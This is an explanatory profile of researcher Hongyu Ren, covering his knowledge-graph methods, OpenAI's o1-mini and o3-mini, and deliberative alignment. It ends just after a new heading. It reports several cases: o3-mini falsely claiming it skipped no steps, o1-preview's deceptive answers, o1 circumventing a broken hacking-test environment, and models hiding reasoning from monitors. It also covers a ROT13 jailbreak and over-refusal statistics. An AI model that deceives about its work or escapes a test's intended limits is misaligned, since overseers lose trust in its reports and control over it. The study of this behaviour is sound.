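# Hongyu Ren's work on reasoning models and deliberative alignment

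## Hongyu Ren's career: from graph reasoning to OpenAI and Meta

Hongyu Ren (任泓宇) is a machine-learning researcher who helped build several of OpenAI's language models and has worked at Meta since June 2025. His main AI safety publication is *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024), on which he is the ninth of fifteen authors. It describes how to train a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. He also worked on o1-mini and o3-mini, two small OpenAI models of the kind the method is meant for. Ren has said little in public about safety, and most of his work is collaborative.

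Ren studied computer science at Peking University, finishing in 2018, and then took a doctorate at Stanford. Tech Buzz China's *REN Hongyu (任泓宇)* (2026), a short career profile, also lists internships at Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Apple. Jure Leskovec supervised his thesis, *Towards neural graph databases* (Ren, 2023), and Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma were on the committee. It is about how to get good answers from a database of linked facts when many of the facts are wrong or missing. The first part covers two methods from 2020, Query2box and BetaE, and the second covers SMORE, a system for training such methods on very large graphs.

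### Query2box: a question as a box

A knowledge graph stores facts as points, which represent entities, and labelled links, which represent the relations between them. For example, a link labelled "citizen" joins Canada to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. To find where Canadian citizens with a Turing Award graduated, a program can follow the "citizen" links from Canada and the "win" links from the Turing Award, keep the people it reaches both ways, and follow their "graduate" links to universities.

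In *Query2box*, Ren, Hu and Leskovec (2020) gave two reasons why this works badly on real graphs: the computation grows exponentially with the size of the question, and a single missing link can lose a correct answer. Filling in the likely missing links beforehand makes the graph denser, which increases the computation further.

Other researchers had already tried to get around this by giving each entity a position in a space of many dimensions (an embedding), representing the question as a point in the same space, and taking the nearest entities as the answers. This method can place a correct answer near the question even when the graph lacks the link that would lead to it. But questions often involve large sets of entities, which a single point cannot contain. In the graphs that Ren and colleagues used for testing, one type of question had almost 600 answers on average.

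They solved this by representing the question as a box. A box has a centre and an offset, which is the distance from the centre to the side in each dimension. Entities remain points, and the answers are the entities inside the box or close to it.

To follow a relation, the method starts from the known entity, which it treats as a box of zero size. Each relation has a centre and an offset, both learned in training, which the method adds to those of the current box. In two dimensions, if Canada is at (0, 1) and "citizen" has centre (1, 0) and offset (1, 1), the result is a box centred on (1, 1) with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (2, 2). Offsets are never negative, so this step never shrinks a box, which suits a relation that leads from one country to millions of people.

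For "and", the method computes a smaller box meant to lie where the input boxes overlap. The new box's centre is a weighted average of the input centres, with a small neural network choosing the weights. Its offset in each dimension is the smallest input offset multiplied by a learned number between 0 and 1. Ren and colleagues considered using the plain geometric overlap but found the learned version more expressive and more robust. However, the learned version can produce a box from two boxes that don't overlap, even when nobody satisfies the query.

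"Or" is harder, because two boxes in different places do not combine into a box. Ren and colleagues proved that using another shape would not solve this without many dimensions. If a graph contains M questions whose answers never overlap, a method that represents each question by one embedding needs roughly M dimensions to distinguish all the combinations "or" can make of those answer sets. In FB15k, a standard test graph with 14,951 entities, they found that M was 13,365. They therefore moved the "or" to the end. Their method rewrites the question as several questions that contain only "and", gives each its own box, and scores an entity by its distance to the nearest box. In the worst case, the number of boxes doubles with every two-way "or" in the question, but they expected it to stay small in practice.

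Ranking the entities requires a distance from a point to a box:

distance = distance outside the box + α × distance inside the box

Here α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The outside part measures how far the point lies beyond the box's sides, summed over the dimensions. The inside part measures the distance from the box's centre to the point or, if the point is outside, to the nearest place on the box's edge.

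For a box with corners (0, 0) and (2, 2) and an α of 0.2, the point (1.5, 1) is inside, so its outside distance is 0. It is 0.5 from the centre, so it scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The point (3, 1) is 1 beyond the right-hand side, and the nearest edge is 1 from the centre, so it scores 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, twelve times as much. If α were 1, the scores would be the ordinary distances from the centre, 0.5 and 2, and the second would be only four times the first. The lower α makes a point's exact position inside the box matter much less than whether it is inside.

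Ren and colleagues generated questions with known answers from the graph. They then trained all the positions and offsets together, moving the correct entities towards each question's box and randomly chosen wrong ones away from it.

They tested Query2box on three graphs, counting only answers that depended on at least one link they had removed, so that no program could find them just by following the remaining links. They measured how often a correct answer ranked in the top three. Query2box beat the best earlier method, which represented questions as points, by 9.8, 3.8 and 5.9 percentage points, or 25%, 15% and 24% in relative terms. The largest gain was on FB15k, where Query2box scored 0.484, compared with 0.386 for the earlier method.

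The gain seems to come from letting the size of a box vary with the question. When every box was forced to have the same size, the score on FB15k dropped to 0.372, below the older method. Extra parameters were not the cause, since doubling the number of dimensions in the older method did almost nothing (0.384). Training on multi-step questions also mattered. A simplified version trained only on single links did slightly better than the full method on single links, but on chains of three it scored 0.173, compared with the full method's 0.303.

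These are relative gains on a hard task. On the second graph, FB15k-237, the average score was still only 0.268.

### BetaE and "not"

Query2box cannot express "not", because the region outside a box is not itself a box. It therefore cannot answer questions such as which presidents lead European countries that have never held the World Cup.

In *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, Ren and Leskovec (2020) replaced the box with a set of probability distributions. Their method, BetaE, uses the Beta distribution, a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The curve is a hump when both are above 1, and it is high at the ends and low in the middle when both are below 1. To negate a question, BetaE replaces a and b with 1/a and 1/b. For example, (2, 2), a hump centred on one half, becomes (0.5, 0.5), a curve that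 is lowest at that point. Negating twice gives back the original, as it should in logic.

The other operations also change. Each relation has a neural network that turns one set of curves into another. "And" takes a weighted average of the parameters, so (2, 4) and (4, 2) with equal weights give (3, 3). "Or" no longer needs a separate operation, because "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)". However, Ren and Leskovec got slightly better results by keeping Query2box's method of moving the "or" to the end.

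On questions without "not", BetaE improved on Query2box by an average of 9.4%, 5.0% and 7.4% on the same three graphs. The scores this time were mean reciprocal ranks, which give a correct answer 1 for first place, a half for second, a third for third and so on. BetaE also made negation possible for this family of methods, but it scored only 11.8%, 5.4% and 5.9% on questions with "not", against 41.6%, 20.9% and 24.6% on those without. A method that always ranked the right answer about eighteenth would score 5.4%. Ren and Leskovec pointed out that questions with "not" were a small part of the training data, with a tenth as many examples for each type.

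Questions with more answers tended to get wider curves, although nobody had trained the model to do this. On one graph, Ren and Leskovec used the width to tell questions with answers from questions without any. Given one of each, this method would correctly tell which was which about 84% of the time.

In the paper's broader impact statement, Ren and Leskovec also warned that an attacker who tampers with the graph could degrade the predictions and mislead users. They proposed more robust embeddings or human checks on the graph as remedies. This early concern about data reliability differs from the question of which requests a chatbot should refuse.

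### From graph queries to language models

Ren began moving towards language models before he left Stanford. In *QA-GNN* (2021), Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues combined a language model with a knowledge graph to answer questions. The same year, he and more than a hundred others wrote the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), so its arguments can't be attributed to him in particular. The report describes the technology he went on to work with, models that learn from broad data and then serve many purposes. They are first trained on a general task for which data is plentiful, then adapted to the task at hand.

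Language models first go through pre-training, in which they learn to predict text from a very large collection. In one version, the model fills the gap in "I like ___ sprouts". Nobody has to label the data, because the text contains the right answer. All later training that shapes the model's behavior is called post-training, and it takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to produce what scored well. A program can score answers that are easy to check, as in arithmetic. For other answers, developers often use a second model, called a reward model.

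Developers also use RL to train language models to write a long chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Language models trained this way are called reasoning models. OpenAI's first was o1, according to Fortune (2025).

Query2box and reasoning models such as o1-mini both work through a problem in parts, but they "reason" by different mechanisms, and Ren's box methods were not an early form of o1-mini. Query2box receives a question already broken down into logical steps and carries out those steps as arithmetic on boxes. It writes no text, and each intermediate box stands for a definite set of entities. A reasoning model receives the question about Canadian prizewinners in plain English and has to find the steps itself. It might write that Hinton is a Canadian citizen with a Turing Award, that he took his doctorate at Edinburgh, and that Yoshua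 Bengio and others still need checking. Any of those sentences could be false, and scoring only the final answer does not test them individually.

At OpenAI, Ren worked on post-training, the stage where developers try to correct a base model's defects and teach it which requests to refuse. This stage matters for safety because, as Bommasani and colleagues stressed, every model adapted from a common base inherits the base's defects.

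### OpenAI and Meta

Ren joined OpenAI in July 2023, according to his entry on IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia. The entry is a weak source for the month, but the date fits the year of his thesis. The best-known list of his OpenAI credits comes from Meta, his next employer. In a memo to Meta's staff, which Fortune published in full, Mark Zuckerberg introduced him as co-creator of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini. Zuckerberg added that Ren had been "leading a group for post-training at OpenAI".

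Zuckerberg used "co-creator" loosely in his memo announcing the new hires. He also gave Jiahui Yu and Shuchao Bi that credit for o4-mini, wrote that Ji Lin had helped build it, and called Shengjia Zhao a co-creator of "all mini models". Counting Ren, five of Meta's recruits alone share credit for o4-mini. Tech Buzz China calls Ren the post-training lead for o3, o4-mini, o1-mini and GPT-4o. The memo supports only the narrower claim that he led one post-training group and had a significant part in the six models.

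Meta signed Ren and three other OpenAI researchers, Yu, Bi and Zhao, on Friday, June 27, 2025, according to a Bloomberg report by Mark Gurman and Kurt Wagner that Fortune carried the next day. None of the four responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Huang had broken the news in The Information, in *Meta Hires Four More OpenAI Researchers*, and noted that four other OpenAI researchers had already gone to Meta. Ren and Zhao had known each other since at least 2020, when Ren and Leskovec thanked Zhao for discussions in the BetaE paper.

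Zuckerberg's memo went out the following Monday. It announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that combined all of Meta's work on large models under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, in partnership with Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. The memo listed Ren as one of eleven new researchers. Meta had good reason to want people with his background. Fortune observed at the time that Meta had not yet released a reasoning model, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had. Zuckerberg wanted a small new group to start on the next generation of models and reach the frontier "in the next year or so". In July he made Zhao the division's chief scientist.

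Ren was still a researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs on June 10, 2026, the date of Tech Buzz China's profile.

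## The small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, and how Ren described them

OpenAI released o1-mini on September 12, 2024, as a cheaper alternative to o1-preview, an early version of its larger reasoning model o1. On October 3, Ren presented o1-mini to the OpenAI Forum, the company's online community, with his colleagues Ahmed El-Kishky and Giambattista Parascandolo. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the recording and transcript of the presentation, includes Ren's explanation of why a small model could compete with a much more expensive one.

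### A long chain of thought in place of a large model

Parascandolo began with tests he had run in 2021 on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. In one, a shop sold 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more, each weighing 7 kilos. When he asked for the total weight, GPT-3 answered 46 kilos, which is the number of bags. When he told it to think about the problem first, it wrote that the first bags weighed 203 kilos and the others 119, and gave the correct total of 322. Nobody had retrained the model. Each line it wrote became part of the input for the next, so it could multiply first and then add.

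This trick was unreliable, and GPT-3 could not sustain it for long. People rarely write down their whole line of thought, so pre-training data contains few good examples to imitate. For o1, OpenAI relied on RL instead. El-Kishky said useful behaviors emerged from this, such as going back to fix a mistake or giving up on a failing approach.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and it grows with the length of the chain of thought. El-Kishky suggested that increasing it could be a new way to improve models, because o1 did better the longer it worked on a problem. The returns diminish, though, since the plot OpenAI published has a logarithmic time axis, and each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the time. On some tasks, such as personal writing and editing, reasoning did not help or even hurt a little.

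A small model does less computation for each word it writes, so it can produce a long chain of thought and still use less in total than a large model. But small models can store fewer facts, and a long chain of thought cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

### How OpenAI trained o1-mini

Ren described two steps in training o1-mini. In pre-training, his team increased the share of reasoning data. For example, if mathematics, code and science were 10% of the training text, tripling their share would cut everything else from 90% to 70%. (These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI has not published the real ones.) The model then went through the same high-compute RL process as o1. Ren acknowledged that this focus on reasoning might leave o1-mini without broad world knowledge, such as historical dates.

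Neither Ren nor OpenAI's announcement gave the model's size, described the problems it was trained on, or reported a test of one step without the other, so readers can't tell how much of the result came from the data and how much from the RL. Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, called o1-mini the most surprising research result he had seen in a year, in a remark that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reposted on his blog. Wei added that he could not "spill the secret", which suggests that the public account leaves out something important.

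The loss of knowledge was large. OpenAI's (2024) system card for the o1 models, the safety and testing report that accompanied them, included results on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. o1-mini answered 7% correctly, compared with 9% for the small GPT-4o mini and 38% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without a long chain of thought. However, o1-mini gave false answers 60% of the time and GPT-4o mini 90%, so o1-mini seems to have declined to answer far more often when it lacked the answer.

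### The country-name demonstration

Ren illustrated the benefit of the extra time with a request for five countries with "A" as the third letter. GPT-4o answered in about three seconds and got all five wrong. o1-mini gave five correct answers in about nine seconds, and o1-preview also succeeded but took longer.

This question suits o1-mini because it needs very little knowledge and a lot of checking. A model that answers immediately has to commit to a name before spelling it out. With a chain of thought, a model can try Canada, find that the third letter is N, and move on to Brazil. Ren did not go through o1-mini's actual chain of thought, so this is only how it might have gone. The contest results are better evidence, because this was a single question chosen for a presentation.

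### o1-mini's scores and price

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2024) compared o1-mini with its other models on several standard tests. These included AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for US high-school students, and Codeforces, a programming contest website that gives its users ratings like those of chess players.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | about 13% | 44.6% | 70.0% | 74.4% |
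| Codeforces rating | 900 | 1258 | 1650 | 1673 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 53.6% | 73.3% | 60.0% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 88.7% | 90.8% | 85.2% | 92.3% |

The AIME figure for GPT-4o comes from El-Kishky's part of the Forum talk. He also gave higher figures for o1-preview (about 56%) and o1 (83%), probably because they were based on the most common answer from many attempts. GPT-4o's score on a single attempt may therefore have been even lower.

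o1-mini's AIME score, about 11 questions out of 15, would have put it among roughly the top 500 US high-school students. On Codeforces it ranked above about 86% of the site's competitors. Its lead of 392 points over o1-preview means that, under the usual rating formula, it would be expected to beat o1-preview about nine times in ten. It cost developers 80% less than o1-preview, so they could run it five times for the price of one comparable run of the larger model.

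On the benchmarks in the other two rows, which depend more on knowledge, o1-mini scored lower than o1-preview, and on MMLU it also scored lower than GPT-4o. OpenAI's human raters similarly preferred o1-mini to GPT-4o for problems that needed a lot of reasoning, but not for tasks mainly about language.

Ren argued that the model was still useful outside science and mathematics. He said friends and users often asked him whether it had any other knowledge. In response, he pointed to its third place on the general leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. That ranking is compatible with its 7% on SimpleQA, since most everyday requests don't depend on obscure facts. He also mentioned a Codeforces competitor who had used o1-mini in a contest and come close to the site's "master" level. The contest took place after the model's release, so the problems could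 not have been in its training data, but it was only one contest and a person was involved.

### o3-mini

Ren presented the next small model, o3-mini, in a livestream on December 20, 2024. Coconote's machine transcript of the event, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, has no speaker labels, but Ren introduces himself in it, and Willison's *Live blog* (2024) also identifies him as the presenter. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, and listed Ren as one of eight people responsible for training.

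The main change was that developers could choose low, medium or high reasoning effort to set how long the model worked on a problem, and so how much test-time compute it used. Their choice also affected what they paid, because OpenAI charged for the chain of thought even though it hid the text from users, as *Reasoning in High Gear*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, explains.

o3-mini's Codeforces rating rose with the effort setting, from 1697 at low to 1997 at medium and 2073 at high, according to figures from the livestream that Willison recorded. Most of the gain came between low and medium. At low effort o3-mini was slightly ahead of o1-mini (1650), and at medium it was ahead of o1, which had reached 1891 by then.

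In his live demonstration, Ren had o3-mini write a small program that sent coding requests back to o3-mini and ran the resulting code. He then used the program to request a script to test o3-mini, at low effort, on the GPQA science questions. The script finished in about a minute, and o3-mini scored 61.6%, close to the 62% Ren said he had measured a few days earlier.

In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini took 7.7 seconds to respond on average, compared with 10.16 for o1-mini. Outside testers preferred o3-mini's answers 56% of the time and found 39% fewer major errors in them on difficult questions. It was also the first reasoning model available to free ChatGPT users.

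### o3-mini's risk ratings

OpenAI rated its models for dangerous abilities in four areas, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Its rules allowed it to release a model only if the rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In the system card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) rated the model low for cybersecurity and medium for the other three areas:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI judged that it did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes laboratory skills.
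- **Persuasion.** Its arguments were about as persuasive as those people write, but not better than the best human writers'.
- **Autonomy.** o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach medium here, mainly because of its programming. With OpenAI's internal tools it solved 61% of a set of real software problems.

The autonomy rating stopped at medium because o3-mini did badly on tests of real machine-learning research. It scored 0% on one test, in which models had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI staff had made. That score is weak evidence that the model lacked the ability, because OpenAI suspected it had failed by repeatedly calling a tool that did not exist. OpenAI described all of these results as lower bounds on what the model could do.

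OpenAI removed o1-mini from its developer service on October 27, 2025, and scheduled o3-mini's removal for October 23, 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed o3-mini among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with its removal on schedule. The next small model, o4-mini, launched in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and had the same shutdown date as o3-mini.

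### Ren's public statements on safety

Ren spoke briefly about safety in the Forum talk, saying that OpenAI was committed to releasing safe models and had "a very high standard of safety". He added that o1-mini had "drastically" improved on GPT-4o in several safety measurements, especially in its responses to harmful prompts and its resistance to jailbreaks.

The first of these is a general statement about his employer, but readers can check the second against two sets of figures that OpenAI published, one with o1-mini in September 2024 and the other in the o3-mini system card four months later. A score of 1 is best.

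| Test | GPT-4o, Sept. 2024 | o1-mini, Sept. 2024 | GPT-4o, Jan. 2025 | o1-mini, Jan. 2025 | o3-mini, Jan. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful prompts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harder harmful prompts | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

StrongREJECT is an academic collection of jailbreaks. Its score measures how safe a model's answers are against the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each prompt, so the numbers are much lower than in the other rows.

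The September figures support what Ren said about jailbreaks. On harmful prompts, they support him only for the harder set, because o1-mini and GPT-4o tied on the standard one. o1-mini also complied with 92.3% of borderline but harmless requests, compared with 91% for GPT-4o, so its better results did not come from refusing more of them.

By January the advantage was much smaller. GPT-4o had caught up on the jailbreaks written by people, and o1-mini's lead on StrongREJECT had fallen from 61 points to 35. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o since Ren made his claim, so the smaller gap doesn't show that he was wrong at the time. The same month, the security company Gray Swan let the public try their own attacks on an almost final version of o3-mini. On average, attacks succeeded about equally often against o3-mini (3.6%), o1-mini (3.7%) and GPT-4o (4.0%).

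Safety training also made o3-mini less willing to answer harmless questions. Before the training, it complied with 99% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Afterwards it complied with 88%, the same as GPT-4o and below o1-mini's 95%. But the training made it safer on the harder harmful prompts. For sexually exploitative content, for example, its score rose from 0.52 to 0.93.

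El-Kishky gave the Forum talk's worked example of safe reasoning, in which a user asks for a historical essay on making poisons from household materials, with details of the preparation. In its chain of thought, the model weighs the request for history against OpenAI's policy on dangerous instructions before answering. El-Kishky expected models to follow the spirit of a policy better as their reasoning improved.

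A doctoral student in the audience then asked about the opposite case, whether the model ever reasoned its way into misbehaving. Ren and his colleagues did not understand the question or answer it, and the host offered to follow up later. El-Kishky had already described a relevant case from a hacking test, in which the target system failed to start and o1 found a way to launch a new copy that gave it the answer. He presented this as useful behavior.

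OpenAI's system card for o1 partly answered the student's question two months later. OpenAI had GPT-4o check about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses and their chains of thought, and GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. In 0.04% of all the responses, o1-preview had made something up and its chain of thought contained evidence that it was aware of this. OpenAI found no cases in which the model deceived a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request.

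The transcript does not label the speakers in the question session, and the host clearly credits only one answer to Ren. In it, he advised against telling o1 models to "think step by step", because they already do so.

Ren's only remark on safety in the December livestream was that OpenAI was opening o3-mini to safety and security researchers before its general release. The presentation of deliberative alignment came after his part. When the presenters joked about asking the model to improve itself next time, a speaker not identified in the transcript replied "maybe not".

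A non-exhaustive search found no later posts or interviews by Ren, and no statement by him on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments or companies should govern AI.

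## How deliberative alignment teaches a model written safety rules

OpenAI published its work on deliberative alignment on December 20, 2024, the day Ren presented o3-mini, and used the method on its o-series of reasoning models. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI's own account of the paper, lists Melody Guan as first author and Ren as ninth. It does not record any author's contribution, so there is no basis for crediting a particular part of the method to Ren.

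### Two faults in earlier safety training

Models that had been through a lot of safety training still complied with some malicious requests, refused some harmless ones and could be jailbroken. OpenAI blamed two faults in the training. Models had to answer without time to work through difficult cases, and they were never shown the safety rules, so they had to infer them from large numbers of labelled examples.

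A policy might forbid instructions for making a drug but allow questions about its medical effects. A model that sees only good and bad answers might learn to refuse whenever the drug's name comes up, a rule that fits most of the examples but is still wrong. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar problem in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Paid raters had rewarded an earlier assistant for evasive replies to harmful prompts. The assistant then often refused to discuss controversial questions, and a single objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation.

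Deliberative alignment deals with the first fault by starting from a reasoning model, and with the second by teaching the model the text of the rules.

### The five steps

One request can be followed through the whole procedure: "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?", an example from Bai and colleagues. (The responses to it below are illustrative, as OpenAI has not published any for this request.)

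1. **Train for helpfulness.** OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be useful and leaves out all safety data. The resulting model complies with any request, including dangerous ones, as BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, explains. It would answer the wifi question with instructions for breaking in.

2. **Collect reasoning about the rules.** Each training request belongs to a safety category, such as illicit behavior. OpenAI puts the safety specification for that category in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives ahead of the user's message. With the rules in front of it, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer. It might note that the policy forbids help with breaking into other people's networks, that nothing suggests the neighbor agreed, and that the policy calls for a short refusal. This step produces a collection of records, each with a request,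 a chain of thought and an answer.

3. **Filter the records.** A reward model that can read the specification scores the records, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. In one attempt at the wifi question, the model might have misread the policy and helped. In another, it might have lectured the user when the policy asked for a brief refusal. Both of those would go.

4. **Delete the rules and fine-tune.** OpenAI removes the specification from the remaining records and uses them for SFT. The model now receives the wifi question alone, and learns to produce the chain of thought that cites the policy, followed by the refusal.

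5. **Run RL.** The fine-tuned model answers more requests, again without the specification. The same reward model, which still has the specification, scores its answers. If a user says the neighbor has gone away and won't mind, break-in instructions should score badly and a reply that follows the policy should score well. The model that comes out of this step is the finished one.

The model learns the text of the rules in step 4. If s is the specification, x the request, c the chain of thought and y the answer, then steps 2 and 4 amount to this:

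collect: sample (c, y) from P(c, y | x, s)

train: increase P(c, y | x)

The second line omits the specification, but the chain of thought still contains passages based on it. In step 2, the model could copy those passages from the system prompt. In step 4, the input doesn't contain them, so the model can only get better at predicting them by storing the rules in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this context distillation.

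With this method, OpenAI doesn't have to include a long policy in every conversation. But the finished model relies on what it learned in training, so it can get a rule wrong, and teaching it a changed rule means making new data and training again. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) raises a further problem, that fine-tuning of this kind treats reciting a rule as at least as important as the analysis that follows.

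No person has to write or label the answers, so the data is much cheaper to produce. But both BlueDot and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment* (2025), warned that the training could then reinforce a mistake in the initial set-up. OpenAI checks the results against human evaluations, but only outside the training loop.

### A disguised request

OpenAI illustrated the method with a chain of thought from o1. The user had written a request in ROT13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "What" becomes "Jung". The user wanted to know the best way to take payments for a porn site without the police being able to trace them, and told the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message.

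In its chain of thought, o1 first decodes the text letter by letter, then consults the policy. It reasons that running a porn site might be legal, but wanting to hide from the police suggests illegal activity, so the user is asking for help with wrongdoing. It then considers the instruction to complete the request and concludes that the user used the code to get around the policy. It replies only, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

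This example shows why the first fault matters. The encoded request looks nothing like the harmful requests in ordinary safety data, and a model that has to answer immediately may not connect the two. Once o1 has written out the plain text, the request is of a familiar kind, and o1 can apply the rule it learned. The specification was not in the prompt, so the references to policy came from training. They are rather loose, since o1 at one point calls the request "disallowed or borderline disallowed" and, in the published extract, paraphrases the policy instead of quoting it. OpenAI selected the example, so it shows how the method is meant to work but not how often it does.

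### How training affects the chain of thought

Steps 3 and 4 act directly on the chain of thought. The reward model uses it to choose which records to keep, and the model then learns to imitate it. In step 5, the reward model receives only the request and the final answer. BlueDot describes this difference, as do Halstead and Westover, who studied dishonest answers from o3-mini.

During RL, the researchers hid the chain of thought from the reward model to avoid teaching the model being trained to write misleading reasoning. If the reward model took off points whenever the chain of thought showed the model considering breaking a rule, the model could improve its score either by no longer considering it or by considering it without writing it down. Both would earn the same reward. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* (2025), compared this to a history teacher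 of his who graded students on their written reflections about how they had done their homework. The students described searching for original sources when they had really used Wikipedia. OpenAI had a practical reason to avoid misleading reasoning, because it was also working on ways to monitor chains of thought for deception.

RL still changes the chain of thought when it is hidden from the reward model, because RL makes everything that led to a high-scoring answer more likely, including the reasoning. By then, step 4 has already trained the model to write reasoning that cites the policy. A model could learn to write such reasoning without relying on it for its decision.

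Halstead and Westover argued that hiding the reasoning from the reward model also creates a new incentive to deceive. They asked o3-mini to work through a program that looks for the factors of 6,340,427 by trying one number after another, then report whether it had skipped any steps. It typically failed to find the factors (1861 and 3407), called the number prime, and often told the user it had skipped nothing. A reward model without access to the chain of thought can't detect a false statement about how the model reached its answer. If the answer itself looks right, claiming to have followed the instructions should score better than admitting to a shortcut.

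To test this, the researchers compared o1 with o1-preview, which they say had not been through the RL stage of deliberative alignment. They collected about 150 responses from each model to five versions of the request. o1-preview falsely claimed to have followed the procedure in 61 responses, and o1 in 123. The result fits their argument, but it is weak evidence that the RL stage caused the difference, because o1 may also have had other additional training. They also suggested that the request to check about 2,500 numbers by hand may instead be so unreasonable that the model treats it as an invitation to pretend.

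Some researchers think RL should reward the reasoning too. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models distinguish safe from unsafe better in their final answers than in their chains of thought. On this view, rewarding only the answer can leave unsafe reasoning behind a safe reply. The paper proposes SARA, which scores both. In half of the training data, SARA also starts the model with a chain of thought that leads toward the wrong answer, to make the model more robust to attacks.

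SARA may well make a model's reasoning more consistent with its answers. But a model that had learned to write acceptable reasoning for show would also look more consistent, so this improvement would not prove that the reasoning was honest. OpenAI's approach accepts some unsafe reasoning in return for a chain of thought that is probably more informative to anyone monitoring it.

### RLHF, Constitutional AI and the dispute over novelty

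In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The people may follow a written policy, but the language model's training doesn't include it. Bai and colleagues noted that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human judgments, too many for anyone to understand their combined effect.

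Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human judgments about harm with 16 short written principles. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". In the first of the method's two phases, a helpful model answers the question about hacking into someone's wifi by recommending a (fictional) app called VeryEasyHack. When told to criticise its answer, it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal, then rewrites the answer to advise against it. Anthropic had the model make four such revisions for each request, each using a principle drawn at random, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the requests and the revised answers.

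In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a separate feedback model uses one of the principles to pick the less harmful answer. Anthropic combined 182,831 of these comparisons with human judgments of helpfulness to train a reward model for RL.

In Constitutional AI, the first model reasons about written rules when it criticises its own answer, but Anthropic left both the criticism and the rule out of the fine-tuning data. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI also removes the rules, but it keeps the model's reasoning about them in the fine-tuning data.

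| Method | What reads the rules in training | What the answering model learns from | Reasoning before it answers a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Human raters, if there is a written policy | Scores based on human choices | None |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | The models that revise and compare answers | Revised answers, then scores | None |
| Deliberative alignment | The model that writes the examples, and the reward model | Reasoning that cites the rules, with answers, then scores | A chain of thought that recalls the rules |

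OpenAI described deliberative alignment as the first method to directly teach a model the text of its safety specifications. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan objected that the core idea was not new. Alexander summarized the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought" and called it a good but straightforward extension of existing technology.

Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, considers deliberative alignment fundamentally different from Constitutional AI. He argued that in Constitutional AI, the model that answers users learns only from better and worse responses, and never learns the text of the constitution or how to reason about it in a particular case. He compared the difference to the one between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He also thinks the reasoning is crucial when a model receives a request its safety training did not cover, such as one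 that is encoded or in another language.

Chan is right about most of the ingredients. By 2022, Anthropic was using written principles, model-written training examples, and a feedback model that read the principles and, in some experiments, reasoned step by step before choosing. Bai and colleagues mention that Anthropic had also used context distillation for its earlier assistants.

Barak is right about what the answering model learns, and the description in *Constitutional AI* supports him. The 2026 paper on safe context learning also credits deliberative alignment as the first work its authors know of to use context distillation to produce detailed chains of thought with safety rules. That is a new contribution, though a narrower one than a new core idea.

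Deliberative alignment would have been much less useful in 2022. Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and that with large models, skipping them made no noticeable difference to how harmless the revised answers were. There was little reason to train a model to imitate reasoning of that quality. Reasoning models later produced chains of thought that were worth imitating. Barak's claim about unfamiliar requests is separate and depends on how the trained models perform.

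## What experiments show about deliberative alignment

### How well o1 refuses

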